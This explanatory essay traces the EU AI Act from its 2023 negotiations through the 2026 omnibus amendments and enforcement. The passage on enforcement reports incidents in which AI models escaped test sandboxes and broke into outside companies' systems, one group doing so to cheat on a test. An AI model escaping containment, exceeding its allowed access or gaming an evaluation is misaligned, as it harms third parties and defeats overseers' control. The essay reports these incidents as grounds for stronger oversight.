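The Parliament's text defined a foundation model as an AI model "trained on broad data at scale", designed to produce general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The model behind ChatGPT is an example. The Commission's proposal had no rules for such models, and its method did not suit them because it depended on knowing what a system was for. A program that ranks job applicants is high-risk because of its purpose, but the developer of a foundation model cannot know whether a customer will use it to rank applicants, write a poem or explain a contract.

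The Commission had assumed that whoever built a high-risk system would get the necessary information from its suppliers. This was reasonable for small models trained for one task, but it works badly when thousands of companies build on one large model that they cannot inspect. In *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results*, the law professor Hacker (2023) argues on economic grounds for regulating the model itself, because fixing a fault once at the source costs less than fixing it in each product built on the model.

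OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The Council adopted its position six days later, too soon to react. It proposed to apply some of the high-risk duties to general-purpose systems, but left the details to later legislation. Developers could also have escaped those duties by forbidding high-risk uses in their terms, according to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an analysis of the final deal. The Parliament, after its quarrel over committees, was still negotiating when ChatGPT passed 100 million users in January 2023, so it had time to respond.

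The committees' May 2023 text put these duties on anyone who provided a foundation model, as Inside Privacy (2023) sets out:

- to look for harm that the model could foreseeably do to people's health, safety or basic rights, to the environment, or to democracy and the rule of law, and to reduce the risk of it;
- to check whether the sources of training data were suitable and whether they were biased;
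- to reach appropriate levels of performance, predictability, safety and cybersecurity;
- to meet environmental standards;
- to give companies building on the model technical documentation and clear instructions;
- to register the model in an EU database.

Providers of generative models, which produce text, images, audio or video, also had to disclose that the output came from AI, design the model not to generate illegal content, and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training. Breaches could cost €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover.

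These duties were in addition to those for applications. Suppose a software company uses a foundation model to build a tool that sorts job applicants. The model's developer would carry out the duties above once, whatever its customers did with the model. Because hiring is on the high-risk list, the software company would have to assess the risks of using the tool for hiring, test it for that use and make human oversight possible. If another company used the same model to suggest recipes, that company would have none of these high-risk duties, and the developer's duties would stay the same.

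### The votes of May and June 2023

IMCO and LIBE adopted the text on 11 May 2023 by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions. They voted separately on banning facial recognition because the EPP had refused to include the ban in the compromise, as Agence Europe reported on the eve of the vote in *Dragoș Tudorache and Brando Benifei confident of support from European Parliament*. The ban passed without the Commission's exceptions. The text let police search recorded footage only to prosecute serious crimes and with a judge's permission. The European Parliament's *AI Act*, a press release issued after the vote, lists further bans on emotion recognition by police, border guards, employers and schools, on the indiscriminate collection of faces from the internet or security cameras, and on a broader range of predictive policing.

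EPP members tried again in plenary to allow live facial recognition in exceptional cases. They failed, and on 14 June MEPs adopted the committees' version unchanged, by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023). Part of the EPP probably voted for the whole text, since votes against and abstentions totalled only 121, well below the group's size. The rapporteurs could therefore go to the Council with a large majority for the law, but they knew that the largest group did not support its best-known ban.

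### The bargain on models

The trilogue began that month. In October Tudorache told Fleming-Jones, in *EU AI Act trilogue to wrangle foundation models, governance issues*, that the three remaining obstacles were foundation models, governance and the exceptions governments wanted for the police. He could not see "any scenario" in which the rules on models disappeared from the text. He expected the negotiators to narrow the definition so that the rules covered only the most powerful models. Spain, which chaired the Council, was working on a similar graduated approach.

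France, Germany and Italy then turned against it. In a joint paper circulated on 18 November, they argued that the law should regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology, because the risks lay in the uses. Developers of foundation models would follow a code of conduct and publish technical information about their models. Authorities could impose sanctions only after repeated breaches, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*.

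This was the Commission's original principle, and it had some merit, since a model that nobody uses does no harm to a job applicant. But the three governments did not explain how a small company could correct a fault inside somebody else's model, and this problem was the Parliament's main reason for wanting rules on models.

Benifei and Tudorache offered a compromise in which they would accept a code of conduct if every provider also had some basic legal duties, such as giving technical information to the companies that built on its model. Models that posed "systemic" risks, large enough to affect society as a whole, would be subject to binding rules on evaluation, testing and cybersecurity. The Spanish presidency replied at a technical meeting on 27 November that it did not intend to go beyond codes of conduct, according to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking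 for solutions to break deadlock*.

The last trilogue opened at three in the afternoon on Wednesday 6 December. After 22 hours the negotiators had a provisional agreement on models, close to a Commission text in which codes of conduct complemented the rules instead of replacing them. It had two tiers:

1. Every provider of a general-purpose AI model, the term that replaced "foundation model", must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training content. Open-source models are exempt from some of this.
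2. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, try to make them misbehave in adversarial tests, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack.

The law presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a measure of computation. The negotiators had discussed thresholds from 10^21 to 10^26. A developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can change the threshold as technology advances.

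The Parliament won binding rules on models, which the three governments had wanted to keep out of the law, and Agence Europe concluded that its approach had prevailed. But the Parliament gave up a good deal of the substance. Its 2023 text would have required every provider of a foundation model to look for and reduce risks, whereas the final text requires this only of those in the upper tier. Hacker counted GPT-4, possibly Google's Gemini and one or two others above the threshold in December 2023.

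### The bargain on policing

The talks resumed at nine on Friday morning, and facial recognition took up much of the day. The Parliament's team still wanted the ban, and governments wanted more freedom for the police. The two sides spent hours in separate rooms examining each other's proposals, according to Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions, Europe’s co-legislators are pulling out*. They reached a deal shortly before midnight, after more than 37 hours of negotiation in all.

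The Parliament did not get its full ban on live facial recognition in public places. Police may use it for three purposes: to search for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; to prevent a specific and present terrorist threat; and to find people suspected of certain serious crimes. The Parliament's announcement of the deal, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, lists murder, rape, armed robbery and environmental crime among these crimes. Each use needs prior authorisation and must be limited in time and place, and the authorities have to assess its effect on fundamental rights. Facial recognition on recorded footage counts as high-risk, and police need authorisation linked to a criminal offence to use it.

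This is much closer to the Commission's 2021 proposal, which also combined a ban with exceptions, than to what MEPs had voted for in June. Governments also obtained an emergency procedure that lets police use a high-risk tool before it has passed its conformity assessment. The ban on emotion recognition survived for workplaces and schools but not for police and border guards, and the ban on predictive policing now covers only predictions based solely on a person's profile or characteristics. The Parliament did keep its ban on building face databases by indiscriminate scraping.

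The Parliament's position on policing was weaker because the EPP agreed with the governments on the main point. The Parliament may also have made Friday's concessions in exchange for Thursday's success on models, but trilogues are closed, so it is hard to know.

| Subject | Parliament, June 2023 | Council, December 2022 | Final text, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live facial recognition by police | Full ban | Ban with exceptions | Ban with exceptions for victims, terrorist threats and suspects in listed crimes |
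| Predictive policing | Ban, including predictions based on location or past offences | High-risk, but allowed | Ban only if based solely on profiling or personal characteristics |
| High-risk test | Listed use and a significant risk | Listed use, unless the output is purely accessory to a decision | Listed use, unless there is no significant risk; always high-risk if it profiles people |
| General-purpose models | Risk and transparency duties for all foundation models | Some high-risk duties, with details left for later | Transparency for all, risk duties for the most powerful |

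### The final vote and the critics

IMCO and LIBE approved the deal on 13 February 2024 by 71 votes to 8, with 7 abstentions, and the plenary did so on 13 March by 523 to 46, with 49 abstentions. The EPP, S&D, Renew and the Greens held about 490 of the 705 seats, so at least 30 or so of the votes in favour must have come from the ECR, ID, The Left or members without a group, and probably more, since nearly 90 MEPs did not vote. Support had grown since June 2023, even though the Parliament had given up the ban that many of its members had fought hardest for.

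Hacker called the minimum standards for models "extremely toothless". He wanted cybersecurity, safety testing and measures against illegal content for all models, because smaller ones could also help someone write malware or make a biological weapon. He proposed lowering the threshold to 10^24 operations, which would have covered GPT-3.5 and the Claude model of the time, and cited a study that put the cost of compliance for models of that size at roughly 1% of their development costs. Benifei said after the deal that correct implementation would be key and that the Parliament would keep watching to ensure "effective rules for the most powerful models", but Hacker's objection was about the models below the threshold. The Commission's power under the Act to lower the threshold without a new law is a better answer to that objection.

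Hacker later called for European supervision of facial recognition, according to Madiega, because some governments might otherwise evade the limits. Tudorache said after the deal that the Act offered "strong safeguards" against abuses of technology by public authorities. The Act does contain safeguards, but they rely on national judges and officials to refuse police requests, and Hacker worried that in some countries they might not.

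Other critics thought the law too strict. During the trilogue, six technology and industry organisations, including BSA and CCIA, had complained about unclear definitions and new copyright duties on top of existing law. The Centre for Data Innovation had estimated that the Commission's original proposal would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years, a figure that experts at the Centre for European Policy Studies disputed. Hacker expected substantial costs for small companies that develop narrow AI models.

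Tudorache replied that the Act "protects our SMEs", and both rapporteurs pointed to regulatory sandboxes, which every member state must provide. A sandbox does not remove the paperwork required to sell a high-risk product, so the significant-risk test matters more for the small companies Hacker discusses. They avoid most of the costs if their system passes the test. Otherwise, they must pay those costs with far less money than the companies that make the largest models.

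## Monitoring and amending the AI Act, and what its negotiators say now

When the negotiators reached their deal in December 2023, Brando Benifei said the Parliament would keep watching how the AI Act worked in practice. MEPs can question the Commission, ask companies to explain themselves and publicise what they learn, but they cannot inspect an AI model, order a developer to change it or fine anyone. The AI Office, a Commission department, has those powers over general-purpose AI models, and national authorities have them over most other systems.

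### The working group

The Parliament scrutinises the Act mainly through a working group that IMCO and LIBE set up in autumn 2024. Benifei became co-chair for IMCO and Michael McNamara for LIBE, according to Kroet's *MEPs Michael McNamara and Brando Benifei picked as European Parliament's AI overseers*. McNamara, an Irish member of Renew who had sat in his national parliament, became an MEP only in July 2024, so he had no part in negotiating the Act.

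The legal affairs committee, JURI, asked to join the group before it formally existed. Kroet, in *European Parliament's legal committee seeks involvement in AI group*, recalled the committees' quarrel over the Act in 2021 and described how such groups work. They examine the secondary rules the Commission writes to fill in a law's details, and they invite officials and companies to discuss new developments. Most of their meetings are private, which may let officials speak more freely but creates no publicity, nearly the only pressure the group can apply.

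Benifei went public with his criticism on 27 January 2025, six days before the Act's first bans took effect. The Commission still had not published its guidelines on which practices the Act prohibits and what counts as an AI system. He told IMCO that the drafting was "not transparent", that nobody could see the latest version, and that the Commission was paying too little attention to warnings about harm to individuals, according to Stieffatre in *European Parliament's monitoring groups note lack of transparency and resources*. The complaint about resources came from Andreas Schwab, a German member of the EPP, at the same meeting, and concerned the Digital Markets Act. He wanted the Commission to hire more staff to match the lawyers of the largest technology companies. The Commission published the guidelines on prohibited practices on 4 February, two days after the bans took effect.

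What MEPs achieved is easier to trace on the code of practice for general-purpose AI models. The Act's duties for these models are short and general, so the Commission asked independent experts to draft a code explaining how developers could fulfil them. The third draft, in March 2025, required developers of the most powerful models to assess a short list of dangers, such as help with cyberattacks and loss of human control. It made considering risks to fundamental rights and democracy optional.

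Later that month Benifei and other MEPs who had negotiated the Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner. They argued that the Act's definition of systemic risk already includes harm to fundamental rights and to society, and that a code could not narrow what the legislators had agreed. The final code of July 2025 kept the short list, but it also required developers to search systematically for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. The MEPs got part of what they wanted, but campaigners had made the same complaint, so it is hard to say how much the letter contributed. The code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it.

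### The AI omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the Act in a bill known as the AI omnibus. IMCO and LIBE shared the file again. Arba Kokalari (EPP, Sweden) led for IMCO, and McNamara led for LIBE while also being one of the two MEPs in charge of monitoring the Act.

McNamara had called the Act "very far from perfect" but a welcome attempt to govern AI. When he was appointed rapporteur, he said that amendments had to improve the law's application without weakening its core safeguards, according to Duball's *Irish MEP McNamara tapped AI Omnibus rapporteur*. In *US pressure has complicated efforts to regulate AI, but Europe must act*, a June 2025 opinion piece in The Irish Times, he wrote that many creators had hoped the Act would hold developers accountable for training on their works, and that without new legislation the courts would have to decide whether developers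 needed permission.

The omnibus was urgent because the duties for most high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026 and the technical standards were not ready. A standard turns a general duty, such as making a system accurate, into tests that a company can carry out. The Commission wanted the duties to begin a set time after it confirmed that the standards were available, with a final deadline that would apply even if they were not. The Parliament wanted fixed dates (Fergurson and Sochacka, 2026, *Plenary round-up*), which were adopted.

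| Duty | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Requirements for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| National regulatory sandboxes | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

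Makers of machinery got a delay, and the Act no longer applies directly to their products. Instead, the Commission can add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the rules on machinery, so that a manufacturer of industrial robots, for example, follows one set of rules. For medical devices, toys, lifts and watercraft, the Commission can limit the Act's application where the laws on those products already have similar AI requirements, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). This could reduce paperwork without reducing safety, but only if the requirements in the other laws turn out to be as strict.

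The omnibus also clarified that the AI Office supervises AI systems built on their provider's own general-purpose model, except in areas such as policing, border control, the courts and finance, where national authorities remain in charge.

### The ban on fake nude images

The one new prohibition came out of a scandal over Grok, the chatbot on the social platform X, which had generated sexualised images of real people without their consent. X reportedly removed the function after regulators in several countries objected, but McNamara did not want to rely on a company's decision. He argued that listing such images among the Act's prohibited practices would give legal clarity and make enforcement easier.

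The Parliament put a ban in its negotiating position, and the final law extends it to material showing child sexual abuse. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. A developer is responsible if it intended the function or if the function was a foreseeable result of omitting safeguards. A business that uses a system is responsible if it deliberately exploits it for this purpose, according to 林 (2026), in *歐盟人工智能法案關鍵時程延宕 歐洲議會投票通過修正案*. The wording on safeguards matters because a ban on apps made only to undress people in photographs would have missed Grok, a general chatbot.

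### For and against the delay

The Parliament and the Council reached their deal in the early hours of 7 May 2026. IMCO and LIBE approved it on 2 June by 93 votes to 4, with 15 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on 'digital omnibus' gets green light* (2026). The plenary approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* breaks down the result by group. Two of the groups, Patriots for Europe and the smaller Europe of Sovereign Nations, date from 2024 and are to the right of the ECR.

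| Group | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPP | 167 | 0 | 1 |
| S&D | 114 | 4 | 11 |
| Patriots for Europe | 20 | 6 | 51 |
| ECR | 13 | 0 | 62 |
| Renew | 57 | 0 | 11 |
| Greens/EFA | 35 | 2 | 9 |
| The Left | 8 | 31 | 2 |
| Europe of Sovereign Nations | 0 | 0 | 22 |
| No group | 9 | 14 | 5 |

Most of the abstentions came from MEPs who wanted to cut more of the Act. Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the ECR, said that the omnibus did too little to simplify the law or support AI development. The Patriots tried to have the omnibus rejected and lost by 468 votes to 135. Greens and The Left argued instead that the Act had not needed reopening and that the EU had "yielded to blackmail", according to Pisonero Hernández in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. Yet three-quarters of the Greens who took part voted in favour. They had welcomed the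 ban on fake nude images, and opposing the omnibus would have meant opposing the ban too.

Nationality also mattered. Of the 73 French MEPs who voted, 57 abstained. *AI Omnibus* (Szczepanski, 2026) reports that they included most of the French members of Renew and the Socialists.

The case for delay is that companies cannot sensibly prepare to comply before they know what compliance requires. A firm selling software that sorts job applicants would have had to comply in August 2026 by guessing what the Act's general wording required. It might then have had to redo the work once the standards appeared, which would be harder for a small company than a large one.

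But the job applicants also wait 16 more months for the protection. *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie* (Köver, 2026) described the deal as softening the law for industry's benefit. In 2025, when the Commission was considering pausing the rules for general-purpose models, McNamara himself warned that a long delay could deprive the law of "the momentum it needs to work". Fixed dates partly address that worry, since the duties will now start even if the standards are not ready, but August 2026 was also a fixed date and companies have seen the EU postpone it.

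### Enforcement after the agent incidents

The omnibus kept the rules for general-purpose models on schedule. Developers have had duties under them since August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to enforce them by demanding documents, requesting access to models, evaluating them and imposing fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) said this made Brussels the world's top AI regulator. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit that evaluates the models had 36 staff.

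A serious incident had already occurred in July, when OpenAI models broke out of a supposedly secure test environment, reached the internet through an unknown flaw in another company's software and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They did it to cheat on the test they were taking, as Stan reported. Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models entered real companies' systems. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet.

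About three weeks after its powers began, the Commission sent developers requests for information on their safety practices and compliance with the Act. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Jahangir that, according to the news service MLex, the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. By mid-October the Commission was also looking into the reported incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. A request for information is an early step that can lead to an evaluation or a fine.

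Axel Voss thought this too little. Uuk said Voss had become very critical of how the Commission was keeping pace with AI, and had complained, among other things, that companies were not doing enough to avoid losing control of their models. AFP's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026) summarises the Commission's position that the Act already forces companies to assess and reduce risks, under threat of huge fines or even bans. Voss and the Commission can both be right, since he is criticising how the powers are used and it is pointing out that they exist. Eleven weeks is a short time to judge a regulator, though a staff of 36 is small for the job.

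More staff would not solve every problem. The incidents happened during companies' own tests, and scientific advisers have called for stronger oversight of models that developers use internally. MEPs who want to go further than the Act have also asked again who should compensate the victims.

### Proposals for global rules

The companies involved in the incidents are American, and several MEPs concluded that European rules would not be enough. In the plenary debate of 22 October 2026, Voss proposed an international inspection regime modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Developers would have to report incidents and test systems before selling them. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green, called for a "strategic AI restraint treaty" like those on arms control. He wanted it to build on the Hiroshima AI Process,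 a set of voluntary principles the G7 countries agreed in 2023, but to be binding and include both the United States and China.

McNamara agreed that Europe had to talk to China and to "sometimes allies in the United States", according to Soares. Alex Agius Saliba of the S&D wanted a global forum of the major technological powers. Alexandra Geese, another German Green, said that technology "cannot be governed by a blog post", referring to warnings that Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, had published online. Kokalari argued that the EU could shape global rules only if it also led in developing AI.

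Earlier in October the constitutional affairs committee had backed a text calling for an international agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, with the EU in a leading role. The plenary adopted it as a non-binding resolution on 12 November by 405 votes to 133, with 60 abstentions, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* (2026).

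The nuclear comparison fits some of these ideas better than others. Inspectors can count uranium and visit the few plants that enrich it, but anyone with a copy of an AI model can run it elsewhere. Inspections might work for training the largest models, which requires huge data centres that are hard to hide. Voss's proposal is the most specific about what developers would have to do. Lagodinsky's depends on persuading Washington and Beijing to accept limits, and neither proposal explains why they would agree.

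Most of the November resolution is about the EU's own institutions. MEPs accepted that AI could help the EU draft and evaluate laws, but insisted that it must never replace human political responsibility. They asked for new rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, including protection of a person's identity and likeness, and for a reform of European electoral law. They also proposed a "European Parliament AI observatory" to help committees evaluate AI laws already in force, according to EUbusiness' *MEPs call for scrutiny of AI impact on democracy* (2026). This would strengthen the kind of scrutiny the working group does now. But MEPs want the observatory to be budget-neutral, so its staff would have to come from elsewhere in the Parliament.

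### Tudorache and Benifei

Dragoș Tudorache began his career as a judge in Romania, did legal work for international missions in Kosovo and became a Commission official dealing with home affairs. In Dacian Cioloș's Romanian government, he ran the prime minister's office and then served as communications minister and interior minister. He became an MEP in 2019, chaired the special committee on AI and led LIBE's work on the Act. He left the Parliament after the 2024 election, before the working group began.

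In April 2023 Tudorache and Benifei were among twelve MEPs who answered a public letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. They found parts of the letter alarmist but agreed that powerful AI was developing fast enough to need serious political attention. They promised rules for foundation models and asked the presidents of the Commission and the United States to call a world summit. The MEPs proposing treaties in autumn 2026 were taking up an idea that both rapporteurs had supported before the Act was finished.

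Tudorache's last plenary debate on the Act as its rapporteur was on 12 March 2024. He called the law a starting point for a new way of governing technology and said the next task was to put it into practice. He expected AI to force Europeans to rethink education, work, warfare and the social contract behind their democracies. He spoke more than two years before the agent incidents, so the speech does not show what he thinks of the Commission's handling of them.

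Benifei has been an MEP since 2014 and has continued to work on the subject. In the same debate he emphasised the banned practices, the fight against discrimination and the rights of workers and citizens. His criticism since then, from the guidelines in January 2025 to the lack of liability rules in October 2026, has mostly been about whether people get the protection the Act was meant to give them.

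Tudorache and Benifei agreed on the Act's main decisions, including binding rules for the most powerful models, and both said its success would depend on how well it worked in practice. They differed more in emphasis than in policy. Tudorache talked about how AI would change societies and about Europe's place in the world, and he saw good rules as necessary for competitiveness. Benifei focuses on the workers and citizens whom AI systems might harm. He also wants a separate liability law to cover what the Act leaves out.
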